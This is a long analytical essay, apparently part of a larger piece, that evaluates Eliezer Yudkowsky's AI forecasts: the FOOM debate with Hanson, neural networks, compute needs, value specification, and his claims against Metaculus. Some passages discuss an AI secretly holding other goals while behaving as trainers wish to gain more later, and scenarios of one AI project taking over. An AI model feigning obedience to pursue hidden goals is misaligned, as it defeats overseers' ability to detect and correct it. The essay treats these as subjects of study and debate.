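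Hanson replied that it was a very small piece of evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without much content. 1a3orn gave Yudkowsky some credit for it, but noted that DeepMind's later program for the video game *StarCraft II* needed human games to get started, and that GPT-4 learned from a significant fraction of everything people have written. Which example counts for more depends on which kind of AI turns out to matter most, and for now the most general systems are those that learned from human writing.

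Yudkowsky's other example was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He said that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many domains and would not have thought such a general system possible. He recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars although the brain has no special region for it. 1a3orn searched the book for this argument and did not find it, though Yudkowsky wrote there that an AI with human-like ability in a field such as biology could also learn many other jobs. He may have made the argument in the comments on the original posts, most of which the book leaves out, but nobody can check how strongly he made it without the text.

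He also said that reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", meaning that GPT-3 had a simpler design and more general abilities than he himself had predicted. On this account, both men were wrong in the same direction, Hanson more so. That would make Yudkowsky the better guide on this question, but it would not show that his own view of AI was accurate. He has acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalised faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson.

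Gwern defended Yudkowsky more strongly in the 2022 discussion, saying he was amazed that anyone could look at the previous decade of deep learning and think it strongly vindicated Hanson. Garfinkel replied that he did not want to claim Hanson had performed well. He agreed that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and had put too much weight on having many different modules. But he thought Hanson was closer to the truth about the importance of computing power and data, and that Yudkowsky's arguments could not justify much confidence in the basement scenario.

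Both sides have cited Christiano. In his defence of Yudkowsky, Habryka wrote that Christiano thought Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad, but he later corrected this. Christiano had disagreed with Hanson on some points, but he thought Hanson had done better than Yudkowsky on how discontinuous progress would be and how much competition there would be. Those are the central questions of the debate, so the correction matters more than most of 1a3orn's individual judgments.

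Christiano argued that AI projects had grown to billion-dollar scale and that giant projects were producing more and more of the important results. He thought it now looked, if anything, even less likely that nine people could take over the world with AI. He saw the argument as now being about whether a $10 trillion company could suddenly grow to $300 trillion, which he considered a completely different question from the one in 2008.

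### What events have settled

Some parts of the debate are close to settled. Cyc did not lead to general AI. AI has progressed enormously while human brain emulation still looks remote, so Yudkowsky was very probably right that AI would come first. Hanson was right that AI would draw on huge amounts of computing power and human knowledge, at least up to its current level. Large companies lead the field and sell products as they go, and none has yet left its rivals far behind.

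No event has settled whether AI will improve itself so fast that one project pulls ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI would be able to sustain its own improvement by the time it was slightly superhuman and could write its own textbooks on AI, and "probably considerably before" then. He has since said that he is confident of such rapid self-improvement, or FOOM, only for an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. The later claim is more cautious, but it can't be tested until AI reaches that higher level.

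AI companies have begun to use their own systems to help build the next ones, which is an early form of the feedback Yudkowsky described. This began inside large firms with rivals close behind them, as Hanson would have expected, but one firm could still break away later. In the model above, rivals six months behind are nearly level while capability doubles every year, but hopelessly behind if it starts to double every week. Whether one firm breaks away therefore depends more on how strong the feedback becomes than on who is leading now.

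Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, defended the basement scenario in his 2025 essay "Foom & Doom". He does not expect language models to lead to superintelligence. He thinks the human brain uses a fairly simple learning method that researchers have not yet discovered. Once they do, he argues, a small group could go from an unimpressive program to a superintelligence with little further research and modest computing power. The essay originally described Christiano as calling Yudkowsky's expectation about small groups a failed prediction. After a reader objected that Christiano had not said it had failed, Byrnes changed this to say that Christiano treated it as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement.

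If Byrnes is right about language models, the success of the big companies is weaker evidence against the basement scenario than it seems. Suppose someone starts out thinking that scenario and Hanson's are equally likely. Suppose also that giant companies had a 60% chance of leading the field by now under Hanson's scenario and a 20% chance under the basement scenario, because a small team might well have found the missing insight already. The probability of the basement scenario then falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. Someone who agrees with Byrnes might raise the 20% to 50%, since companies can make great progress with other methods until someone finds the insight. The probability then falls only to about 45%.

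These numbers are invented, and Yudkowsky gave none in 2008 that could replace them. If an AI at one of today's giant companies took off within a few weeks, he would have been right about the speed and about a single project getting far ahead of the rest of the world, but still wrong about the small team and the desktop computer.

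## What he expected of neural networks, computing power and machine understanding of values

Yudkowsky's predictions of a small team and a desktop computer both came from his expectation that people would work out how intelligence operates and then write a program that does the same. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argues that this view was shaped by the AI of the time, which was closer to ordinary programming than to machine learning. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that improved by rewriting its code, whereas engineers now improve AI mainly by training it.

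### Programming a mind and training one

Someone who programs intelligence from insights decides what the parts of the program are and what each part does. Someone who trains a neural network writes a much shorter program with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which start at random values. The engineers show the network examples, measure its error E, and move each weight w a little in the direction that reduces the error:

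new w = w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step, and ∂E/∂w is how fast the error grows as the weight increases. Take a network with a single weight that should turn 2 into 6. If w starts at 1, the network outputs 2, and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope is −16, so with η = 0.1 the weight rises to 2.6, the output rises to 5.2, and the error falls to 0.64. A few more steps bring w close to 3, though nobody programmed the network to multiply by three.

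Developers train a language model this way, with billions of weights and an enormous amount of text, and the error measures how badly the model guessed the next word. They can read every weight but mostly can't say what rules the weights encode. They improve models mainly by adding data, weights and computing power, which favours rich companies. A programmed mind would improve as its designers' theory improved, which is why a few brilliant people in a basement seemed enough to build one.

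### What he wrote about neural networks

In September 1998, a member of a mailing list suggested that memory, imagination and intuition would emerge from artificial neural networks. In his reply, *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) defined classical AI as treating symbols as the basic units of computation, and connectionism, the neural-network approach, as the idea that "you cannot explicitly program intelligence". He was defining terms rather than making a forecast, but two years later his institute predicted that data and computing power would not be enough.

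His best-known statement on neural networks is the essay "Logical or Connectionist AI?", which MinibearRex (2012), in a rerun post of the same name, dates to 17 November 2008. Yudkowsky praised backpropagation, the standard way of calculating the slope for every weight in a network with several layers, and said it worked well on many practical problems. He objected to the sales pitch that neural networks must be the answer because symbolic AI had failed. He pointed out that neural networks had also been "failing" to produce real AI for thirty years, and said that this fact alone supported no particular conclusion. He also thought symbolic systems would never become generally intelligent, even on a computer the size of the moon.

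A commenter using the name of Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who co-wrote a famous book on the limits of early neural networks, complained that researchers hid what their networks could not do. Yudkowsky defended some of what he had written, but added, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts." In another essay of the period, he mocked people outside the field who still thought of neural networks as the revolutionary new idea, writing, "Talk about your aging hippies." He also ridiculed people who expected a network to become intelligent because it was parallel and complicated like a brain.

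Individually, most of these passages make sound criticisms of other people's reasoning, such as that two things that share one property need not share another. But one critic on LessWrong collected the passages and asked whether someone who expected neural networks to succeed would have written them. A defender answered that the networks of 2007 did not lead directly to modern AI, because researchers had to make other discoveries first. The defender accepted, however, that the passages count against Yudkowsky's sense of which research approaches would work.

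The defender also suggested that if Yudkowsky had seen the promise of neural networks, he might have kept quiet about it because he thought they were hard to make safe. The critic replied that Yudkowsky could have published a cryptographic hash of the prediction and revealed the text later. The critic seems right, because nobody can credit a forecaster with a secret prediction without proof like this. He also mocked neural networks, which would be an odd thing to do if he wanted to avoid drawing attention to them.

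Most researchers would have done no better. Minsky's article *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy* describes a field split between people who hoped neural networks would soon overtake symbolic systems and people who thought symbols were the only workable approach. Gwern, who was interested in neural networks in 2008, recalls that they were astonishingly unimpressive at the time and that one of the most enthusiastic laboratories could show little more than a win in a contest to read handwritten digits. He thinks everyone except Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was wrong about when deep learning would succeed, and that Legg was wrong about other important things. Yudkowsky credits another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, with predicting that deep learning would work at all. Yudkowsky's miss therefore doesn't put him below his contemporaries, but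 deferring to him in particular makes sense only if he forecast better than they did.

He did better on safety. In a 2008 paper on AI and global risk, he wrote that with a neural network "the user has no idea how the neural net is making its decisions". He described a nightmare in which the world ends up with powerful, public AI techniques that cannot be used to build safe AI without redoing decades of work. This was a warning rather than a forecast, but it describes today's worry about opaque systems well. Gwern thinks opacity was always Yudkowsky's main objection to neural networks. Gwern's reading fits the 2008 paper better than it fits the remark about hippies, which was about neural networks' failure to produce intelligence.

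The paper also supports the defenders' reply that his argument for risk never depended on the method used to build AI. He had already said that opaque methods would be worse than well-understood programming, so he did not need a new argument when opaque minds arrived.

### How much computing power he thought AGI needed

People still repeat the estimate he gave Hanson, that a desktop computer from 2008 or even 1996 could run a human-level mind. *Is it possible to prevent AGI* attributes to him the view that a home computer from 1995 would be enough, and suggests that being safe might mean going back to machines from about 1985. It also reports an estimate by Byrnes that AGI could probably run on one modern gaming card, the RTX 4090, with 16 gigabytes of memory.

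In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes reasons from the brain and takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second as a very conservative upper limit on what AGI needs, which is close to the card's 8.3 × 10¹³. A commenter objected that such chips handle brain-like circuits very differently from a brain, so the two numbers may not be comparable. A home computer in 1995 managed roughly 10⁸ operations a second, so even if Byrnes's limit is right, reaching Yudkowsky's figure would take a design that needs about a million times fewer operations a second than that limit.

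Yudkowsky has criticised this way of estimating. Hans Moravec calculated from the retina that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second, and expected human-level AI when computers reached that speed, around 2010. *Moore's Law* summarises Yudkowsky's objection as asking why AGI should require the same computing power as a brain. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can run on 20 watts. This is a good criticism of Moravec, but it also weakens Yudkowsky's own estimate, because if the computing power required depends on a design that nobody has found, nobody can know that a 1995 desktop is enough.

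Running a mind also takes far less computing than finding one by training. Ajeya Cotra estimated that a finished human-level program might need 10¹⁶ operations a second, and that training it would take around 10³³ operations in total. A computer just fast enough to run the program would therefore need 10¹⁷ seconds, or about three billion years, to train it. Yudkowsky's desktop estimate covered only running a mind, because he expected people to design it.

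The claim that some undiscovered AI program would run on a 1995 desktop has been a poor guide to how researchers would make progress, though no result so far can refute it. People who relied on it would have watched for clever programmers and paid too little attention to companies buying chips.

### What he said after AlphaGo and GPT

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016. A LessWrong user later recalled hearing from someone who had worked at MIRI that the result surprised Yudkowsky. Another reader remembered an online discussion, some time between 2014 and 2017, in which he accepted that the success of deep learning was evidence but still doubted that neural networks were the main way to reach AGI. These are weak sources, but they suggest that he changed his mind several years after deep learning took off.

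Yudkowsky claimed only after the fact that AlphaGo Zero fitted his side of the debate with Hanson. In 2021 he told Christiano that AlphaGo and its successors had surprised people who shared Hanson's outlook, and complained that such people could always find some measure afterwards on which progress looked smooth. The complaint is fair, but he too chose his example after seeing the result, since he could recall no advance predictions from the years before AlphaGo.

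He and his colleagues have been more open about failing to foresee progress in language. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) quotes Bensinger's admission that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for instance before it matched people in general scientific ability. Bensinger called this an update to some of their models. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023, "We did not expect GPT-4 to happen," and explained that the steps along the way are harder to predict than the endpoint. He credits Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, with foreseeing that larger networks would lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3.

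Barnett also found a 2010 exchange in which someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied that this was well said. Computers have handled English well since at least 2023, and none yet controls Earth's destiny. "Modestly" is too vague to score, but anyone who took the claim seriously would have expected a much shorter gap between the two achievements, or no visible gap.

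| When | What he said or endorsed | Kind of statement | What others thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Data and computing power alone will not produce general intelligence | Prediction | Much of the field agreed |
| 2007–2008 | Looking like a brain is no reason to expect a network to be intelligent | Criticism of others' reasoning | Neural networks seemed far from general AI |
| 2008 | Neural networks are opaque and a poor basis for safe AI | Warning | Their developers were mostly not thinking about the question |
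| 2008 | A desktop computer could run a human-level mind | Estimate of what is possible | Moravec and others used the brain's computing power as a guide |
| 2010 | Understanding English is almost as hard as controlling the world | Prediction, in someone else's words | Few expected fluent language models within about a decade |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero fits his picture better than Hanson's | Retrodiction | Hanson called it very small evidence |
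| After 2020 | GPT-3 was simpler and more general than he had expected | Retrodiction with a concession | GPT-3 surprised many researchers too |

### Barnett's reading of the old texts

The early arrival of language ability led to a dispute about alignment itself. GPT-4 answered moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant. Some critics concluded that Yudkowsky had predicted machines would not understand human values and had been wrong. Barnett rejected that version and said so several times in his post, but he thought a narrower criticism was correct. It depends on keeping three things apart:

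- Understanding: the system can work out what people value, though it may not reveal this.
- Specification: people have a usable function that takes any outcome and reports how good people would judge it to be.
- Caring: the system acts to bring about the outcomes that people value.

Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. He argued that MIRI had thought it would be hard both to specify those values and to make an AI care about them, and that GPT-4 had made specifying them look much easier. People can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good, and it answers about as well as an ordinary person, whereas a system that merely understood human values might lie or stay silent. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he agreed that making an AI care about them remained an unsolved problem.

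Barnett's main evidence was "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky's 2007 essay about a genie. In it, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and the genie can grant this by throwing her out. Yudkowsky wrote that people value many things besides her distance from the building, such as her health, and that a full description of their judgements would be finite but not small. Barnett took the essay to mean that the hard part is getting all those judgements into the wish.

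Soares made a similar point in a 2017 talk, using the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, and explained that Mickey's goal had left out other things Mickey cared about. He said most of the critical work was in designing a way for the system to learn values and in correctly connecting the result to the part that pursues goals. Barnett read this as naming two problems. He also cited a page on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped write, which described the wish for a function that outputs the true value of any state of the world. According to the page, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal as of 2017.

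MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes at length, supports both sides. It warns that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals is not sufficient, because its makers must also build it to pursue them, a distinction Yudkowsky later insisted on. But the same passage calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form, and proposes that the machine learn them from data instead. The idea that a machine could learn values from examples was therefore not a surprise to MIRI. It presented this learning as a serious research problem, though, and companies made much of the progress on it as a by-product of training models to predict text.

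### The reply from Yudkowsky and Bensinger

In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He called prediction straightforward in theory and shaping a system's preferences hard. He said the genie essay shows that what people need to put into those preferences is large and intricate, so an already unreliable process has to work even better. He compared GPT-4's moral knowledge to low-friction ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if such a machine were possible but are no reason to expect one. Barnett replied that Yudkowsky had attacked a view the post explicitly disclaimed.

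Yudkowsky also wrote that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about preferences, not prediction. That is too sweeping a summary of the old texts. Soares described learning the objective and connecting it to the system as separate tasks, and the requirement on the Arbital page is a function, not a motive. Yudkowsky is right, though, that none of the quoted passages contains a prediction that a superintelligence would not be smart enough to understand people.

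Another commenter wrote that everyone agreed about what a superintelligence would understand, but that Yudkowsky had expected this understanding to come only just before superintelligence or even after it, when it would be too late to use. Bensinger conceded that language had been a surprise but denied that it had ever been a major part of the problem, and asked how good language software would help. The commenter suggested making AI systems reason in text that people can read. Bensinger appreciated the example but did not think it made the problem much easier.

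Bensinger says caring is harder because reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. A system with bad reasoning habits will make mistakes in astronomy, economics and everything else, and training will correct them. A system that secretly wants to calculate digits of pi can still make excellent predictions. It can even behave exactly as its trainers wish if it concludes that obedience will get it more digits later.

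1a3orn, who had graded the debate with Hanson, answered that trainers choose which behaviour to penalise. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, training penalises misconduct just as it does factual mistakes, and it corrects finer points as the system improves. Bensinger's pi example is a real problem for this argument, because trainers can reward only the behaviour they see. The argument still weakens the general claim that training puts no pressure on preferences.

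A different commenter tried to state the problem in terms of complexity. Suppose training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the examples, and each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its chance. If the good goal takes K₁ bits to describe and a bad one takes K₂, the odds are

good : bad = 2^(K₂ − K₁) : 1

If the good goal takes 1,000 bits to describe and the bad one takes 990, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against the good goal. A system that understands the world better can describe both more briefly, perhaps in 20 bits and 10, but the odds stay the same because the difference is still 10 bits. On this argument, GPT-4's understanding of values helps only if it makes good goals simpler relative to bad ones, and GPT-4's answers to moral questions don't show whether that understanding has done so.

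### What would count as evidence of caring

One defender of MIRI's view imagined a computer with unlimited processing power that predicts text by simulating all of physics. It would answer moral questions as well as GPT-4, but it would contain no goals and no simple concept of human values that anyone could point it toward. The defender concluded that we can learn almost nothing about how hard alignment is from good answers, and that only evidence about a system's internal workings would help.

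Critics asked how anyone could then know that GPT-4 merely predicts preferences and does not have them. One demanded to know what observation would have been different if the claim were false. This is a strong objection to anyone who is confident that current models don't care, but a weaker one to someone who says only that nobody can tell. Another supporter of MIRI's view took a more testable position. He thought current models do care about people's preferences to some extent, and that the question was whether they still would once they became much more capable. He said he would change his mind somewhat if developers, without relying on extra filters, made models that users could not trick into misbehaving.

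Participants also disagreed about whether a usable specification is worth much. Barnett agreed with a summary of his view in which a designer could write "call GPT and ask it what's good". A sceptic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that a stranger would be too slow and would know too little about the decision, whereas designers could build a language model into the system.

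Yudkowsky would not want to put a model's picture of human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence in any case. He would rather instil ideas such as low impact, which he thinks are missing from the training data because people don't live by them. A commenter pointed out that people do write about those ideas, so the data contain them. Yudkowsky called the rise of language models a small update in favour of alignment success, since human sentences might end up at the centre of an AI's thinking. But he called the success of deep learning "a huge update against alignment success", because it is so opaque. Someone objected that engineers can read and change every number in a network. But as the training example shows, they can do that without knowing the rule.

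A year later, Barnett had not changed his mind, though he thought he had worded the post carelessly. Bensinger acknowledged that MIRI should have been more explicit about the difficulty of getting a goal into a system at all. These admissions narrow the dispute over the texts. MIRI's writers did present specifying human values as a real obstacle, and it has turned out easier than they suggested. How far this should lower someone's estimate of doom depends on how likely they thought it was that an AI could be made to care about those values. Suppose survival requires solving both problems. Someone who gave each a 50% chance would raise their estimate of survival from 25% to 50% once specification was solved. Someone who gave specification 50% but caring only 5% would go from 2.5% to 5%, and would still put the chance of doom at 95%.

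## Refusing to give dates and claiming to outpredict Metaculus

By 2022 Yudkowsky had long since stopped saying when he expected AGI, so there was little to compare with other people's forecasts. That spring he said on Twitter that forecasters on the website Metaculus were only then reaching conclusions he had reached years before. In response, Jotto999 complained that he was boasting without a track record.

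### Why he would not name a year

Yudkowsky explained his refusal in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which attacked a report by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had estimated how much computing it would take to train a human-level AI and used that to forecast when someone would pay to do it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

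The essay is a dialogue with invented speakers, one of whom accuses Yudkowsky of having shorter timelines than Cotra's. He replies that he considers naming years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He fears that if he put his intuitions into numbers and relied on them, the numbers would be "stupider than my intuitions". He also thinks timelines are bad for people's mental health and that others might cope with them worse than he does. But he admits his behaviour seems to reveal a median "well before 2050".

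A second speaker, representing Open Philanthropy, points out that Yudkowsky's implicit forecast must have a median. Yudkowsky answers that he has not tried to make his brain produce one. He concedes that this is no defence, since anyone who plans ahead treats some dates as likelier than others, but he does not trust any number he might attach to his forecast.

Yudkowsky argues that AGI will arrive when the computing power available meets the computing power AGI requires. Available computing power is easy to graph, but nobody knows how to graph the requirement, which falls as researchers learn more. In an earlier interview, Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said that the point at which AI can strongly improve itself was not "known to be near, nor known to be far". He added that ignorance calls for a wide range of dates, not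 for confidence that the event is distant.

He recalls in the 2021 essay that he once had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005", and he now thinks the correct answer in 1999 was "I don't know." This partly answers Garfinkel's complaint that Yudkowsky had drawn no forecasting lesson from his early misses, though it doesn't address the nanotechnology forecast.

Yudkowsky did say that Cotra's dates were too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* later found that she had come close on spending and the price of computing, but had put progress in algorithms at 30% a year when it was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 243 times as efficient at 200% a year, compared with 3.7 times at 30%. Yudkowsky had argued that researchers would keep finding methods that needed less computing than the one she assumed, so the error was in the direction he had described.

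Yudkowsky gets less credit for this than he might, because he did not derive an earlier date from that argument. When the Open Philanthropy speaker presses him, he says that Cotra's method provides very little information about when AGI will arrive. He says separately that his own model, which readers never saw, gives an earlier date.

### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Metaculus is a forecasting website that the scientists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin started. Moderators edit each question so that readers can agree afterwards on what happened. Users then submit probabilities, which they spread over the possible years if the question is about a date. They do not buy or sell shares, as traders on a prediction market do. The site combines their answers into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. If five people say 2027, 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2100,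 the unweighted median is 2035, and it stays at 2035 if the last person changes their answer to 2200. When a question resolves, the site scores everyone who took part.

Metaculus community forecasts have been fairly good overall. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives them an average Brier score of 0.127, about half the 0.25 that always answering 50% would earn. The same analysis found that the community was less accurate on questions where its forecast had moved more. Few forecasts have moved as much as the one for AGI, which is a reason to be cautious about that forecast.

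Two relevant Metaculus questions opened in 2020. One asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear, meaning a single system that passes several language tests and also plays a video game. The other asks about a "general" AI system and sets harder tests. Among other things, the system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold.

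### What he claimed in April and May 2022

On 18 April 2022, after the forecast date on Metaculus's question about weakly general AI had moved up by about five years, Yudkowsky wrote that to be a slightly better Bayesian is to spend one's life watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that one had "jumped ahead" of six years before. He wondered whether Metaculus would do better to forecast what its own forecast would be in three years.

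The date had moved about as far again by 12 May, when DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm. Yudkowsky wrote that other people needed "strange inputs" to reach conclusions they could have worked out without them. He added, "I didn't update off this."

Yudkowsky did not literally say that he had a better record than Metaculus. Jotto999 first wrote that Yudkowsky had "claimed" a great forecasting record, but changed the word to "implied" after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, objected. Yudkowsky then went further in the comments, saying that his April question had implicitly predicted another move within three years. He called this "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one".

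One commenter thought the six years were counted from AlphaGo's victory in 2016. On this reading, Yudkowsky had already taken deep learning's success into account, while the Metaculus forecasters did so only after seeing the models of 2022. That may be what happened, but he published no date in 2016 that anyone could compare with theirs.

Kokotajlo agreed that Metaculus should have moved earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. David Johnston, who had forecast on the question himself, gave a reason the move might still have been sensible. He had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system, even once it was possible. His date had been 2034, when the community's was 2042, and he moved it to 2026 after Gato removed that doubt. Someone considering only AI's growing capabilities could fairly have ignored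 Gato, but the question also depended on what developers chose to build.

### When a forecast should not drift

Yudkowsky's criticism rests on a rule of probability. Let p be the probability that someone gives today to AGI by 2040, and let p′ be the probability they will give next year, after seeing news they cannot yet see. If they reason consistently, then

E[p′] = p

where E is the average over everything the news might turn out to be. Suppose someone now says 40%. Next year a laboratory will either reach some milestone, which would raise their estimate to 60%, or fail, which would lower it to 20%. If both results are equally likely, the average is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%, and the forecast is consistent. If they privately think the laboratory has an 80% chance of success, the average is 52%, and they should say 52% today. Yudkowsky applies the rule to himself in *Biology-Inspired AGI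 Timelines*, where he remarks that if he expected an argument to change his mind, "I would've updated already."

The rule is about averages, and a sound forecast can still move the same way most of the time. Suppose AGI has a 4% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever has happened before. The average wait is then 25 years. In 96 years out of 100 nothing happens and the expected date moves one year later. In the other four AGI arrives, and the date drops by 24 years. The two balance exactly:

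0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 24 = 0

Even this balance can fail for a median, which is what Metaculus reports. In the same example, the median wait is about 17 years, and the median date would move later by about a third of a year per year on average, even though the forecaster makes no mistake. A large move toward earlier dates is therefore slightly more surprising than it looks, which helps Yudkowsky's case.

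The table shows how the dates moved. The 2022 figures come from comments under the post by Jotto999, where Bensinger said the date had fallen from 2052 to 2035, apparently on the general question. Most of the later figures come from saved copies of two Metaculus question pages, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The March 2026 date comes from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and the last row comes from Metaculus's list of AGI questions.

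| When | General AI | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the moves of spring 2022 | 2052 | 2042 |
| After them | 2035 | |
| July 2022 | June 2036 | |
| September 2022 | July 2043 | |
| Some time after that | March 2038 | |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | |
| July 2025 | | May 2027 |
| August 2025 | | April 2027 |
| October 2025 | | October 2027 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | August 2028 |

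Anyone who said in early 2022 that 2052 was much too late was right about where the forecasters would move, since their date was 22 years earlier by early 2025. But the forecasters' dates did not always move earlier. The general date moved seven years later between July and September 2022. It moved another two and a half years later in the 17 months after February 2025, so the forecasters' expected wait grew from about five years to about six. The weakly general date moved 16 months later in the 11 months after August 2025.

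A commenter called artifex used this volatility to argue against Yudkowsky's claim of an advance prediction. The general date moved so much that artifex gave an 80% chance that it would move earlier by five years at some point in the next three years, and expected it to move later by five years at some point as well. Both happened. If a forecaster with real foresight were certain to predict the earlier shift correctly and an ordinary one had an 80% chance, Yudkowsky's success would raise the odds that he has real foresight by a factor of only 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. He was also right if his question is read more strictly, as a prediction that the date would be earlier at the end of the three years. An uninformed guess would have had about an even chance of being right about that, so this success raises the odds by a factor of at most two.

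Crowd forecasts can also drift because Metaculus has thousands of questions and people leave old forecasts standing for months. Giving recent forecasts more weight reduces this problem but does not remove it. Someone who notices that a median is out of date is not necessarily better at predicting AI. Neither question has resolved, so the table shows that the forecasters changed their minds but not yet which of their dates was closest to the truth.

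### Jotto999's objection and the replies

Jotto999 compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps saying that a recession is coming and that nobody can know when, then reminds everyone of the warning each time the market falls. Jotto999 says that to earn prestige for forecasts, a person must register them in advance, word them so that people will agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck. Yudkowsky kept his own forecast to himself while criticising people who met these conditions.

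One commenter had found Yudkowsky's arrogance charming in 2008, when he seemed to be right about almost everything the commenter could check. By 2022, the commenter thought it intimidated students into deferring to him even when he was obviously wrong. Christiano complained from experience that Yudkowsky repeatedly presented himself as better than others at predicting things and used this as a reason to dismiss their arguments.

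Kokotajlo offered a narrow defence. He said that he too would expect to beat the typical Metaculus forecast on AGI, but that he expected to do worse than the site on most other subjects. He would not claim a better record, because he barely had one. These positions are consistent, since a doctor may reasonably think she knows more than a crowd about one disease without having published any forecasts. But Kokotajlo also said that outsiders who did not know the literature on AI could reasonably defer to Metaculus instead of to him or Yudkowsky, so he largely agreed with Jotto999 about deference.

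Bensinger also thought Yudkowsky was only calling Metaculus wrong about one very hard question. He did not want Yudkowsky to get much public credit for it, since Yudkowsky had not clearly said beforehand how far off the dates were. Bensinger made a small update in Yudkowsky's favour and moved on. A small update seems about right, because "well before 2050" was on record in December 2021, when the general question stood at about 2052.

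The commenter adamShimi defended Yudkowsky's refusal to give numbers, saying that Yudkowsky thinks there is too little evidence for a precise date. Jotto999 replied that someone who is very unsure can submit a very wide distribution. adamShimi answered that a person's uncertainty can be too tangled to write down honestly as a distribution, so giving a precise forecast would be like picking one of an equation's many solutions and calling it the answer. Even so, others could have scored a rough and very wide distribution.

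The fear that stated numbers are worse than intuitions is harder to dismiss, because forcing a hunch into a number could distort it. In the interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky cited Philip Tetlock's psychological research on unusually accurate forecasters, and said that they often know Bayes's rule but "rarely make up specific probabilities". This gives his refusal little support, because although Tetlock's forecasters seldom worked through Bayes's rule with explicit numbers, they did put a numerical probability on every question. Tetlock used those probabilities to measure their accuracy. Jotto999 used the same research to argue that people get better at stating probabilities with practice.

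Another commenter, lc, thought anyone working on AI safety loses by publishing dates. If the dates are right, everyone will be dead, and if they are wrong, opponents will use them to make the forecaster look like a crank. This is an incentive to withhold dates, but it applies equally to saying that AI will probably kill everyone, which Yudkowsky had already done. Someone else replied that a concrete date might move people to work on the problem.

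A later reviewer, David Manheim, agreed with the post's main point but thought it focused too much on Yudkowsky. He wrote that few people in the community had a substantial forecasting record, and that others in it also held strong opinions that conflicted with those of tested forecasters.

### What he could have registered

Yudkowsky could have quickly answered much of this criticism by posting a probability distribution over dates. Metaculus lets users draw one with sliders, and Jotto999 would have accepted a screenshot. Yudkowsky could also have turned his April question into a forecast, such as a 90% chance that Metaculus's date for weakly general AI would be earlier in three years than it was that day. Three years later the date was earlier, so that forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.01.

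In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky also writes that if developers scaled up the exact GPT architecture and trained it with the methods of the day, he mostly suspected it would level off not very far beyond GPT-3. To make this prediction scorable, he would have needed to name a test, a score, a deadline and a probability, and to say how much the design could change before it counted as a different architecture. Without those details, people can still argue about whether later models prove him wrong.

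He could even have tested his fear about numbers privately on Metaculus, where users can create and resolve private questions that don't affect their public scores. For each of fifty short-term questions, he could have written down whether he expected the event, then a probability, and later checked which was more accurate.

Some commenters thought Metaculus was a poor use of his time. One complained that its points were worthless and that it rewarded people merely for taking part and updating constantly. Another answered that the site also shows users their calibration and how they compare with the community. Metaculus has since introduced a score that is negative for anyone who does worse than chance, but it still sums scores across questions, so accurate people who forecast more get higher totals.

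Even a short list of predictions would have been informative. If Yudkowsky were no better than the Metaculus community, with an independent 50% chance of beating it on each question, he would have had only about a 2% chance of beating it on 15 or more questions out of 20. Success on short-term questions would be some evidence, though not proof, that he could predict when AGI will arrive. As Jotto999 argues, people who are well calibrated over three years are more likely to be well calibrated over thirty than people who have never checked their calibration.

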